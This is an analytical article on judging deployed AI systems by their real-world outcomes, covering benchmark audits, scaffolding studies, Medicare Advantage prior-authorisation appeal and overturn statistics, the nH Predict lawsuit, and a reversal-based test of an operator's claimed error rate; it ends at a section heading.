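# Evaluating deployed AI systems by their outcomes

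## What benchmarks measure and what deployment adds

Outcome-based evaluation assesses an AI system by its effects on people after an organisation deploys it. It is more common to test the underlying model on prepared questions, outside of real use.

A rejected rental application illustrates the difference between what benchmarks measure and what deployment adds. A person in the United States applies to rent a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would pay part of the rent. The landlord orders a report from a tenant-screening company, whose software gives the applicant a low score, and the landlord turns the applicant away. What evidence would show that the software works as it should?

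SafeRent sold a score for rental applicants, on a scale from 200 to 800. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes critics' allegations that the score ignored the financial protection of vouchers, which cover about 73% of the monthly rent on average, and that it was disproportionately low for Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop issuing automated "approve" or "decline" recommendations for certain voucher applicants for five years. Even if a test had shown that the score sorted past tenants well, on average, into reliable and unreliable payers, that result would not have settled either allegation.

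A deployed system is a model together with its instructions, tools, interface, users, staff and rules in actual use. In the rental case, that includes the landlord who reads the score and any house rule for handling a low one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score models under set conditions. Alignment is how closely a system's conduct matches the aims and limits set by those entitled to set them. Who is entitled to set them is a separate question of legitimacy. An outcome measure is a quantity that records what happened to people or institutions because an organisation used a system, so using one requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system.

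An output is what the software produces, such as a score, a paragraph or a label on a post. An outcome is what follows for people. The same low score costs the applicant nothing if the landlord shrugs it off, and costs a home if the landlord treats it as final. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a path from a system's output through its practical use to its downstream effects, and they complain that most published figures stop at the start of it. Their example is an "11% hallucination rate", the share of answers in which a model makes something up. The number leaves out 11% of what, for whom and under which conditions. It also leaves out whether readers notice the invention or copy it into their next document. (Both authors are building a sponsor-supported forum for testing AI in use, so they have a stake in the complaint, but it seems correct.)

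### Four levels of evidence

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the point more exactly. They distinguish four levels at which someone can collect evidence about alignment:

- Model level: properties that training gives to the model itself.
- Response level: the quality of single outputs to fixed inputs, for instance whether an answer is true or follows the instruction.
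- Interaction level: conduct over a whole exchange, such as asking about an unclear request, keeping track of what the user has said, or helping the user check an answer.
- Deployment level: the conduct of a complete system inside a workflow, under an organisation's policies and oversight.

Most benchmark evidence, on their account, comes from the response level, while the claims that matter to the public concern the deployment level. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

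B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. S is the scaffolding, meaning everything the operator wraps round the model: prompts, memory, document retrieval, interface and tools. C is the context, which covers who the users are, what the task is and who oversees the work.

In their hypothetical example, two clinics use the same model to help with treatment decisions. One passes each question straight to the model and shows the first reply. The other adds a wrapper that makes the model collect the patient's history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. When a clinician asks both about a drug interaction, the plain deployment answers the question as asked, while the one with the wrapper identifies the missing patient information and makes no recommendation until someone supplies it.

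Any test T of the model alone gives the same result, T(M), for both clinics because they use the same M. But their behaviour differs, so no rule for inferring B from T(M) can be right about both, however good the test is. Statisticians call B non-identifiable from M. An evaluator can avoid this problem only by holding S and C fixed or by showing that they make no difference.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that an inference from M to B can go wrong, not how far wrong. If wrappers changed behaviour only slightly, testing the bare model would be enough for most purposes. How much S and C matter is an empirical question, and so is whether existing benchmarks already capture them.

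### What sixteen benchmarks score

Vishwarupe and colleagues audited the coverage of ten influential benchmarks, plus JudgeBench, which tests AI judges, as a control. Anticipating the objection that this sample was small, they added five more, including the large HELM and MMLU-Pro suites. Two trained coders from outside the author team read each benchmark's papers and documentation and rated it on eight dimensions, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). In the main audit, the coders supported every score above zero with a quotation. Nobody ran a model, because the audit concerns what each benchmark scores rather than how models perform on it.

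Sixteen benchmarks on eight dimensions make 128 cells, and the coders agreed on 120 of them. Raw agreement flatters coders when one answer is much more common than the others, so the team also reports Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 120/128 or about 0.94, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each score. The reported kappa of 0.87, which is high by the usual conventions, implies a p_e of about one half. This is plausible because 93 of the 128 final scores are zeros.

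All sixteen benchmarks scored zero on verification support, the team's term for whether a system helps its user check an answer, for example by stating its uncertainty or citing evidence. τ-bench was the only benchmark to score above zero on a related dimension, the user's control over how the model reaches an answer, and it received partial credit. It tests tool-using agents in simulated conversations under policy rules.

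Every benchmark in the set scored 0 for explanations, but the coders disagreed about HELM. One gave it a 1 because it includes explanation metrics. The other held that those metrics serve researchers and do nothing for users, and under the team's conservative rule the final score was 0. The disagreement matters little because a 1 means that a benchmark contains explanations without testing whether they help anyone. With either score, the audit found no benchmark that tests this. A more serious reservation is that the eight dimensions come from research on human–computer interaction. The team concedes that a rubric drawn from another tradition would have produced a different audit.

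Benchmarks built on realistic data still leave a gap between what they measure and what happens in deployment. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million real conversations between people and chatbots, but it grades a single final response against a checklist. Safety benchmarks can have the same limitation. AIR 2024 is meant to connect academic testing with regulators' requirements, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that it examines models in isolation and in single turns.

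The audit also does not cover how a system affects people who don't use it, because its dimensions mostly concern the user. The refused tenant, for example, never used the system, and help in checking the score would have gone to the landlord.

### How much the scaffolding matters

Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether the missing measurements would change anything. They gave 15 medical, legal and technical prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. One set was a plain chatbot prompt. The others told the model, respectively, to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, and to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two coders rated the transcripts without seeing which instructions the model had received.

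Twelve of the 15 prompts left out something the model needed to know. For those twelve, the mean scores for verification support, again from 0 to 2, were these:

| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Support checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

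The instruction to support checking raised Claude's score to the maximum on all twelve prompts and did not change GPT-4o's. Llama did best with no special instruction, although its differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.063). So an evaluator cannot measure a scaffold's effect once and add it to any model's score. The table also conflicts with a rule that the same paper proposes, under which evidence from a lower level gives an upper bound for the levels above it, because Claude scored only 0.42 in plain chat but reached the maximum with the instruction.

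This evidence is thin, as the team acknowledges. Each mean is based on twelve prompts. No real users took part, so the coders could judge whether a text offered help with checking, but not whether anybody would have checked. Only the instructions varied, so the experiment provides evidence about S but not about C.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a far larger study, seems at first to give the thesis less support. Gringras ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six models on four safety benchmarks, with the models answering directly and inside three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds each changed the pooled safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance as equivalent to no effect. Across the whole experiment, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

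The remaining scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into pieces, sends them to separate model calls and merges the replies. It lowered pooled safety by 7.3 points. Some of that drop is probably a measurement artefact, because the splitting step removed the answer options from most multiple-choice questions. Gringras found that switching identical questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats shifts scores by about 5 to 20 points.

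But the averages hide large changes in opposite directions. On one benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better on the same questions. An operator runs only one configuration, so the 0.5% figure offers little reassurance. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The two studies together suggest that a bare-model score is often a fair first guess, but that an operator can't tell from the score when it is a bad one. Both studies score outputs without examining what happened to anyone as a result.

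### Where scores and usefulness part

Mondal and Bhardwaj assemble 28 cases from education, software engineering, healthcare and law in which, they say, a system did well on its benchmark but failed at what mattered in use. They draw three reasons for the gap from these cases.

In "proxy displacement", something easy to measure replaces what people want. Developers commonly grade coding assistants by whether the generated code passes a set of tests, yet in one of the cases about 40% of the completions from GitHub's Copilot contained a known type of security weakness. In "temporal collapse", evaluators mistake a short-term result for a lasting effect. Mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms after two or three weeks, but reviews found weak and mixed evidence of benefit at longer follow-up. In "distributional concealment", a good average hides poor results for some group, as in the SafeRent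 case.

The paper is a useful catalogue of mechanisms, but it provides almost no evidence of how common the gap is, because it doesn't explain how the cases were found or chosen. Each case was included as an example of divergence, and nobody counted the systems whose benchmark scores predicted their usefulness well. Mondal and Bhardwaj call the gap systematic "rather than anecdotal", but a collection made this way cannot establish that.

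The details are also uneven. The paper gives the number of cases as 28 in one place, 25 in another and 24 in the caption of a table that lists 28. Its argument is about generative AI, but several entries are not, including COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, and a study of heart-monitor alarms in intensive care. The entry on AI-written study notes is an inference from research on memory and isn't based on a deployment. According to the main text, a widely used model for predicting sepsis missed 67% of cases, but the table lists its performance as high or reasonable.

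Their positive proposal holds up better. They define a system's utility as a change in what a person can do:

U = C_after − C_before

In this formula, C is a list of indicators, such as the quality of a person's decisions or what they retain, for a given person, goal, setting and moment. (This is not the C that stands for context above.) They prefer to keep U as a list for each group because they think adding everything up hides who loses. In their invented example of a company that adopts a coding assistant, the values are +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers and −0.5 for security review. The definition suits people who work with a system better than people who are subject to someone else's use of one, who mainly care whether the decision was right and what they can do if it was not.

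### The objection from usage data

Companies with large deployments might argue that they don't need further measures of deployment because they already log use automatically, compare versions of a product by showing them to different users, and watch their operational figures every day.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that clicks, response times, retention and task completion show whether a system meets the goals of the organisation that runs it, but not whether users could check what they were told or who had to correct mistakes.

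That criticism seems right about the usual metrics, but it doesn't rule out using usage data. Users often want task completion too, and an operator could log reversed decisions as easily as clicks. The problem is which events get logged. A screening company's customers are landlords, so a high renewal rate would show that landlords are satisfied but would not reflect how refused applicants were treated. Schwartz and Waters make a related point that feedback buttons and incident logs lag behind events and are prone to survivorship bias, because people who have given up on a tool no longer report on it. Publishing usage data only partly solves this. Several AI companies have begun to do so, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but evidence remains particularly sparse on risks that arise when AI systems interact with financial, educational or healthcare systems.

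Even accurate records can fail to support a claim based on them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) show this with self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. US regulators collect crash reports, but a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash, so crash counts cannot be used to rank companies without mileage. For its own safety analysis, Waymo had the mileage, 7.14 million miles without a human driver, and could compare its crashes with a benchmark for human drivers. Waymo had this figure because it runs the cars, but it also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues do not dismiss such studies, but they ask for open methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

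Their warning also applies to outcome measures, because the bodies that hold records of complaints and appeals mostly keep them for purposes other than evaluation. Even so, four kinds of evidence show more directly than a benchmark how a system affects people like the refused applicant. Appeals and reversals show how often people challenge adverse decisions and how often a reviewer changes them. Distributional effects show how a system's benefits, errors and burdens fall on different groups, particularly minorities. A correction record lists, with dates, the errors an operator found, the decisions and rules it changed, and the people it compensated. Ongoing authorisation makes permission to operate depend on fresh evidence, presented to someone who can withdraw that permission.

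## Appeal rates and overturn rates

When someone appeals against a decision, a reviewer has to look at the case again and record a result. Suppose an organisation makes D adverse decisions in a year, people appeal against A of them, and reviewers reverse R, wholly or in part. These counts give three ratios:

appeal rate = A / D

overturn rate = R / A

share of adverse decisions reversed = R / D = appeal rate × overturn rate

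All three can change even when the accuracy of the original decisions does not. The table below describes an invented insurer that denies 1,000 requests, 300 of them wrongly. In the first three rows, reviewers reverse every wrong denial they see and uphold every correct one. In the last row, they are more lenient and also reverse 15 correct denials.

| How appeals work (invented figures) | Appeals by the 300 wrongly denied | Appeals by the 700 correctly denied | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Share of denials reversed |
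| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary denial letter | 60 | 35 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.0% |
| Appeal form in every letter | 120 | 175 | 29.5% | 41% | 12.0% |
| Appeal needs a doctor's statement | 30 | 7 | 3.7% | 81% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary letter, lenient reviewers | 60 | 35 | 9.5% | 79% | 7.5% |

The overturn rate is highest in the row where the fewest wrongly denied patients get their care. An insurer in that position could halve the rate without improving any of its decisions, by making appeals so easy that people with weak cases also appeal. The ratios also leave out mistaken approvals, because patients don't appeal approvals.

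### Medicare Advantage in 2024

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its beneficiaries are now covered by private insurers through a scheme called Medicare Advantage. The government pays these insurers a fixed monthly sum per enrollee, so they have a financial reason to approve less care. For many expensive services they require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives the care. Some insurers use AI to help review these requests.

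The insurers send their counts to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme. The health-policy research organisation KFF compiles them. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers decided about 52.8 million requests that year and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered. The rest is multiplication:

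4.1 million × 0.115 ≈ 472,000 appeals

472,000 × 0.807 ≈ 381,000 reversals

0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093, or 9.3% of denials reversed

Insurers reverse four in five of the denials that people appeal, but more than nine in ten of all denials stand. Critics and insurers can therefore each cite an accurate figure in their favor. People never appealed about 3.6 million denials, and the data don't show whether those denials were correct.

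In these figures, a partial approval, such as 10 therapy sessions out of 14 requested, counts as a denial, and a partial reversal counts as a reversal. About 73% of the denials in 2024 were complete refusals. The figures exclude disputes over payment for care the patient has already received.

Appeal rates ranged among insurers from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, and overturn rates ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Kaiser therefore reversed about 0.8% of its denials, compared with 9.3% for the whole market.

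Even the number of denials, which is the denominator of the appeal rate, depends on which services an insurer requires doctors to get approved. UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per enrollee and denied 12.8% of them, while Humana received 2.2 and denied 5.8%. UnitedHealth's denial rate is more than twice Humana's, yet both companies issued about 13 denials per 100 enrollees. When an insurer stops requiring approval for routine services, its figures lose many easy approvals, so its denial rate rises even if it denies nothing it would previously have approved.

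Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, requires prior authorisation for only a few services. Patients appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022, and reviewers overturned 28.7% of the appealed denials. The breakdown by service resembles the invented table above. Patients appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while for non-emergency ambulance transport they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. The overturn rate for equipment was more than double the rate for ambulance transport, but reviewers reversed about 1% of all equipment denials, compared with 5% of ambulance denials.

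### The first public reports, for 2025

A federal rule now requires many insurers to post their prior-authorisation figures on their websites. The first reports, covering 2025, were due by the end of March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026) collects these figures for the largest insurers in three markets. The markets include Medicaid managed care, in which private companies cover people on low incomes, and individual policies sold through the federal Affordable Care Act marketplace website.

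| Market | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned | Lowest and highest overturn rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | 40% (Kaiser) to over 90% (Centene) |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | 22% (CVS) to 81% (UnitedHealth) |
| Marketplace | 18% | 43% | 16% (Health Care Service Corporation) to 54% (Centene) |

The 67% for 2025 is not directly comparable with the 80.7% for 2024. The 2024 figure covers all Medicare Advantage insurers and both standard and urgent requests. The 2025 figure covers six companies with 69% of enrollees. It includes only standard requests because the rule doesn't require insurers to publish appeal results for urgent ones.

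KFF also averaged the two years differently. For 2024, it could divide all reversals by all appeals. For 2025, insurers had to report percentages but not counts, so KFF weighted each insurer's percentage by its enrolment. The two methods can give very different results. In a hypothetical case, two insurers have equal enrolment, and one overturns 90% of 9,000 appeals while the other overturns 40% of 1,000. Pooling the appeals gives an overturn rate of 85%, while weighting by enrolment gives 65%. The weighting probably lowered the 2025 overturn rate in the same way, because Kaiser has the lowest overturn rate and, judging by 2024, very few appeals for its size. It may also account for part of the apparent rise in the denial rate from 7.7% to 12%, because UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, has few requests per enrollee and a high denial rate.

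It is also not entirely clear which appeals insurers counted. In its guidance, CMS tells them to combine internal appeals with later appeals to outside bodies, but KFF notes that CMS seems to have added this clarification only in early 2026, shortly before the reports were due. The 2024 data cover only the insurers' own reconsiderations.

Without counts, nobody can use the required figures to calculate the appeal rate for 2025 or the share of denials reversed. An insurer that reports 0% of denials overturned on appeal doesn't have to say whether it rejected every appeal or received none. A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would require insurers to report the counts. Until then, differences between insurers within a year are more informative than changes between years. Kaiser had the lowest Medicare Advantage overturn rate and Centene the highest in both years.

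### Denials of nursing-facility care

National totals combine hospital stays with scans and wheelchairs. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) obtained more detailed data on the requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024 for care after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals. The table adds denial and appeal rates for those two types of hospital from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The table's last column is the product of the two before it.

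| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Share of denials reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The 95% overturn rate drew most of the attention. HHS OIG concludes from it that insurers initially denied some patients care they needed, a modest conclusion that looks sound. The office also says the rate raises concerns about the denials nobody appealed. That is fair, but the rate cannot simply be applied to those denials. Reversals can establish, at best, a minimum number of errors. Nursing facilities look much less exceptional when measured by the share of all denials that were reversed.

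The rate is higher still at the level of single companies. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) quote the full report as showing that the company reversed 99.7% of appealed nursing-facility denials. When a reviewer grants nearly every appeal, the process has almost stopped working as a review, because it isn't sorting good denials from bad ones. Perhaps nearly every patient who appealed had a strong case, or perhaps the insurer gives way to whoever complains. The rate would be the same in either case, but an outside clinician could find out which is true by rereading the files.

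HHS OIG also compares the organisations that made the first decisions. naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth's parent group, processed half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. The denial rate was 40% for people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% for other enrollees.

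### What else moves an overturn rate

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, blames missing documents for many of the reversals. According to *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), AHIP replied that doctors' offices often send information with the appeal that they left out of the original request, and that the inspector general did not separate administrative denials from clinical ones. If a reviewer refuses an incomplete request and then approves the complete one, each decision may be correct on the evidence available at the time.

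Missing paperwork must explain some reversals, but AHIP gave no figure in its reply. It also doesn't easily explain the variation between insurers. HHS OIG found that overturn rates for rehabilitation hospitals ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. Missing paperwork could produce that gap only if hospitals forgot documents much more often with some insurers than with others, and in that case the insurer's form would be a likely cause. The form is part of the deployed system, so a delay caused by a confusing form is one of the system's outcomes. The obvious remedy seems to be making insurers give a reason for every reversal, as suggested by Miranda Yaver, a health-policy researcher whom Connole interviewed. Outsiders could then separate bad denials from billing errors and changes in the patient's condition.

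Appeal figures leave out some reversals. According to the American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026), CMS allows an insurer to reopen a denial when new information arrives, for instance after a call between the insurer's doctor and the patient's. If insurers correct the simplest mistakes this way, the remaining appeals will be harder cases, which will lower the overturn rate.

The overturn rate also depends on who files the appeal. The same newsletter passes on a tip that when an insurer asks a hospital to deliver a denial letter, the hospital should have the patient sign a form that lets it appeal. A hospital has staff who know the rules and its own reasons to want a bed free. The overturn rate rises if the hospital appeals only strong cases and probably falls if it appeals everything.

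When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two markets in KFF's August analysis have no such automatic review, and KFF reports that the inspector general suggested this may help explain their lower overturn rates. The reviewer's decisions also affect the star ratings CMS gives Medicare Advantage plans. KFF points out that an insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to concede them rather than risk losing before the independent reviewer.

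The outside reviewer's record is at least consistent with this. Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments* shows that the reviewer's overturn rate fell from 7.1% in 2016 to 3.0% in 2022, while its cases per 1,000 enrollees rose from 3.1 to 5.6. The article suggests that insurers may have got better at applying the coverage rules, and that the star ratings may have pushed them to handle appeals more accurately. Any improvement seems to have come late in the process. The insurers' own overturn rate stayed above 80% in every year from 2019 to 2024, so there is little sign that their initial denials were getting more accurate.

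### Software, staff and the nH Predict lawsuit

None of these figures separates denials by software from denials by people, and neither the counts sent to CMS nor the new public reports include that breakdown. The proposed Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025 would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI, according to KFF. The House Ways and Means Committee approved a 2026 version in July, according to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*.

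Such a category would be hard to define. The large insurers told Senate investigators that a human reviewer had to make every final denial. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations says it documented ways employees may have felt pressure to follow the machine's recommendation. If a reviewer signs whatever the software proposes, the denial would still appear in the statistics as a human decision. Computer errors can also lead to denials without any AI. The American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022) describes a case from an earlier inspector general's report in which an insurer had the wrong tax number for a physical therapist, treated the therapist as outside its network and refused to pay. The insurer noticed the programming error only when auditors asked for data.

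The best-known dispute over software in these decisions concerns nH Predict, a naviHealth tool. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action that began in November 2023, families claim that UnitedHealth used the tool to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements. Accounts of the case often mention a 90% error rate, which Humanoid Liability, a website on AI litigation, correctly labels as alleged. No court has found it to be true. The 97% overturn rate that the inspector general reports for naviHealth doesn't confirm it, because that rate covers only patients who appealed, concerns admissions to nursing facilities, and includes denials regardless of what part the tool played in them.

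UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says the tool makes no coverage decisions. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a statement in which Optum describes it as a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need.

The lawsuit may never test how accurate the tool is. Federal law displaced several of the families' claims, and the surviving claims concern breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the dispute is about whether they did. The *Order* (2026) issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later. It required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted from it and whether they designed it to replace doctors'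 judgement. But it lets the company withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool, which an independent test of its accuracy would need.

The same order cites a Senate finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and its software, nH Predict, in 2019. Because UnitedHealth adopted both at once, the finding doesn't show whether the software caused the increase.

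A ruling is some way off. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the families until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and sets December 6, 2027 as the approximate date by which the case should be ready for trial. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a defence concerning the families' claim that they overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

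CMS is trying AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began in six states on January 1, 2026. According to KFF, it covers services including skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. The best comparison for its appeals would be the older prior-authorisation programmes in traditional Medicare, which had an overturn rate of 28.7% in 2022. Medicare Advantage would be a worse comparison because its star ratings give insurers a reason to concede appeals. To learn much about the AI's contribution, CMS would also need to compare WISeR's overturn rate with results for the same services reviewed without AI.

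### Four readings of a low appeal rate

Nearly nine in ten Medicare Advantage denials are not appealed. People may accept the decision, not know that they can appeal, find that an appeal would take too much time or strain their health, or no longer expect to win. The appeal rate doesn't show which of these reasons applies, so evaluators need other evidence to find out.

| Reading | Evidence that would support it |
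| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | Independent reviewers uphold most of a random sample of unappealed denials, and patients say later that they agreed with the decision |
| Ignorance | Patients cannot say how to appeal, and appeals rise when the denial letter explains it plainly |
| Cost | Patients know the procedure but were too ill or too short of time, and appeals rise when somebody files for them |
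| Resignation | Patients expected to lose or stopped after earlier rounds, and appeals rise when they learn how often others win |

An organisation could run most of these tests cheaply, for instance by changing the letter for a randomly chosen half of its patients. The sample of unappealed denials matters most because patients can accept a wrong denial when they trust the insurer, so a satisfaction survey alone would not show whether the denials were correct.

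The evidence so far consists mostly of reports from people who help patients. Questions about denials made up nearly a third of calls to the Medicare Rights Center's helpline last year. The center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* describes callers who don't know how to begin an appeal and others who cannot wait for one. It also cites the inspector general's full report, in which patients who appealed a nursing-facility denial waited around six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more. Yaver adds that older people whose memory or reasoning is failing have difficulty appealing, and that relatives often have to do it in the middle of a family crisis.

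Resignation is easiest to see when the same patient has to appeal repeatedly. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) describes insurers that approve a nursing-facility stay and then end coverage early. One patient, an 82-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis and a broken leg, was expected by her doctors to need at least eight weeks of care. She received her first termination notice after seven days. She appealed six notices in all and spent about 20 hours a week on the appeals. After the last denial she left, her wounds got worse, and she lost the leg. A count of appeals would not distinguish her from a patient who went home because she agreed that she was well enough.

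Her case was not a freak. Acentra, a company that reviews such terminations for Medicare in 29 states, found that 27% of insurers' notices were repeats during the same stay. One patient received 12. In the repeat appeals, Acentra's reviewers disagreed with the insurer 77% of the time. (Lipschutz works for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients, but these figures come from the contractor.)

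Contented patients have no reason to call helplines or advocates, so evidence from these sources proves that ignorance, cost and resignation stop some patients from appealing, but not how many. Kaiser's appeal rate of 1.6% may be low because Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group, which could let doctors and insurer settle most disagreements before anyone files a request. It may also be low because patients whose doctors work so closely with the insurer have nobody to take up their case. Kaiser overturned half of the denials that its patients appealed, so satisfaction can't fully explain the low rate.

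Procedure clearly affects appeal rates to some extent. Patients whose nursing-facility cover is about to end receive a notice explaining how to make a fast appeal to an outside body. RACmonitor's *Why Are Patient Appeals More Common Than Expected?* reports that one of the two contractors then handling these cases and hospital discharges received over 200,000 appeals in 2022. We can't calculate an appeal rate without the number of notices, but this many appeals is hard to reconcile with the idea that older patients rarely want to contest a decision.

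The trend in Medicare Advantage also counts somewhat against the idea that satisfaction is the main reason people don't appeal. The appeal rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. If most of the people who hadn't been appealing agreed with their denials or had weak cases, the extra appeals should have noticeably lowered the overturn rate, but it stayed above 80%. This inference is uncertain, because the mix of denials may have changed and insurers may have become quicker to concede. Still, the trend suggests that many patients who never appealed would have won.

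## Using reversed decisions to test a claim of accuracy

Suppose an operator claims that no more than 3% of its adverse decisions are wrong. Appeals give a poor estimate of the actual error rate because people choose whether to appeal. Those with a strong case, a lot to lose or a helpful doctor probably appeal more often. The invented insurer's overturn rate ranged from 41% to 81%, depending on how appeals worked, while its true error rate stayed at 30%. To convert the overturn rate into the error rate, an evaluator would need to know how often people appeal wrong denials and how often they appeal correct ones.

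The same appeals can still establish a minimum number of wrong denials. If reviewers reverse 60 denials because they were wrong, then at least 60 denials were wrong, regardless of who appealed or why. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) turn this minimum into a test of an operator's accuracy target. All three work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and they write about the removal of posts, but the reasoning applies equally to denials of care. Their paper is theoretical, and they did not try the test on records from Meta or anyone else.

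### The reversal bound

The test starts with an error budget, b, the highest error rate that the operator declared acceptable before knowing the results. The operator makes D adverse decisions in a defined group, such as all automated removals under one policy, in one country and language, during one half-year. An unknown number of these decisions, F, are wrong. Reviewers reverse R of the D decisions on appeal.

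If every reversal corrects a real error, the reversed decisions are all among the wrong ones, so R cannot be larger than F. In practice a reviewer may grant an appeal by mistake or as a gesture of goodwill. Let e be the share of reversals that did not correct real errors. Then

F ≥ (1 − e)R

and, dividing by D,

error rate = F / D ≥ (1 − e)R / D

If (1 − e)R / D is greater than b, so is the error rate, and the operator has missed its target.

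In the paper's example, a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, reverses 47,000 of the removals and has an error budget of 3%. If every reversal corrected an error, at least 4.7% of removals were wrong. Nobody knows e exactly, but an evaluator can calculate how large it would have to be to rescue the platform:

break-even e = 1 − bD / R = 1 − 30,000 / 47,000 ≈ 36.2%

The platform could reject the finding only by arguing that more than a third of the appeals it granted were undeserved. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even value so that readers can judge for themselves. A platform can measure e by asking reviewers to decide a sample of granted appeals again without telling them the earlier result.

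"Wrong" here means wrong by the operator's own rules. A platform that applies a bad rule consistently would pass.

An evaluator can run the test before all the appeals are in, because the number of reversals can only grow. In the example, the count passes 30,000 when about 64% of the reversals have arrived. A platform heading for 150,000 reversals would pass that mark at 20%. Repeating the test doesn't require an allowance for false alarms, as repeated checks of a random sample would, because the test involves no sampling. If e is above zero, its value has to hold for the reversals counted so far, since early reversals may include an unusual number of undeserved ones, such as a batch of goodwill restorations.

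Similar arithmetic applies to harmful posts that a platform fails to remove. Suppose the platform also removes 140,000 posts only after users report them and a reviewer agrees that it should have acted earlier. Even if all 1,000,000 original removals were correct, the platform caught at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%, of the violating posts, so it missed any target of 95%. This calculation is easier to get wrong, because the million must include every violating post that the platform removed by any route. If a separate system had correctly removed another 2,000,000 such posts, the maximum would be 95.5%.

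### What the test assumes

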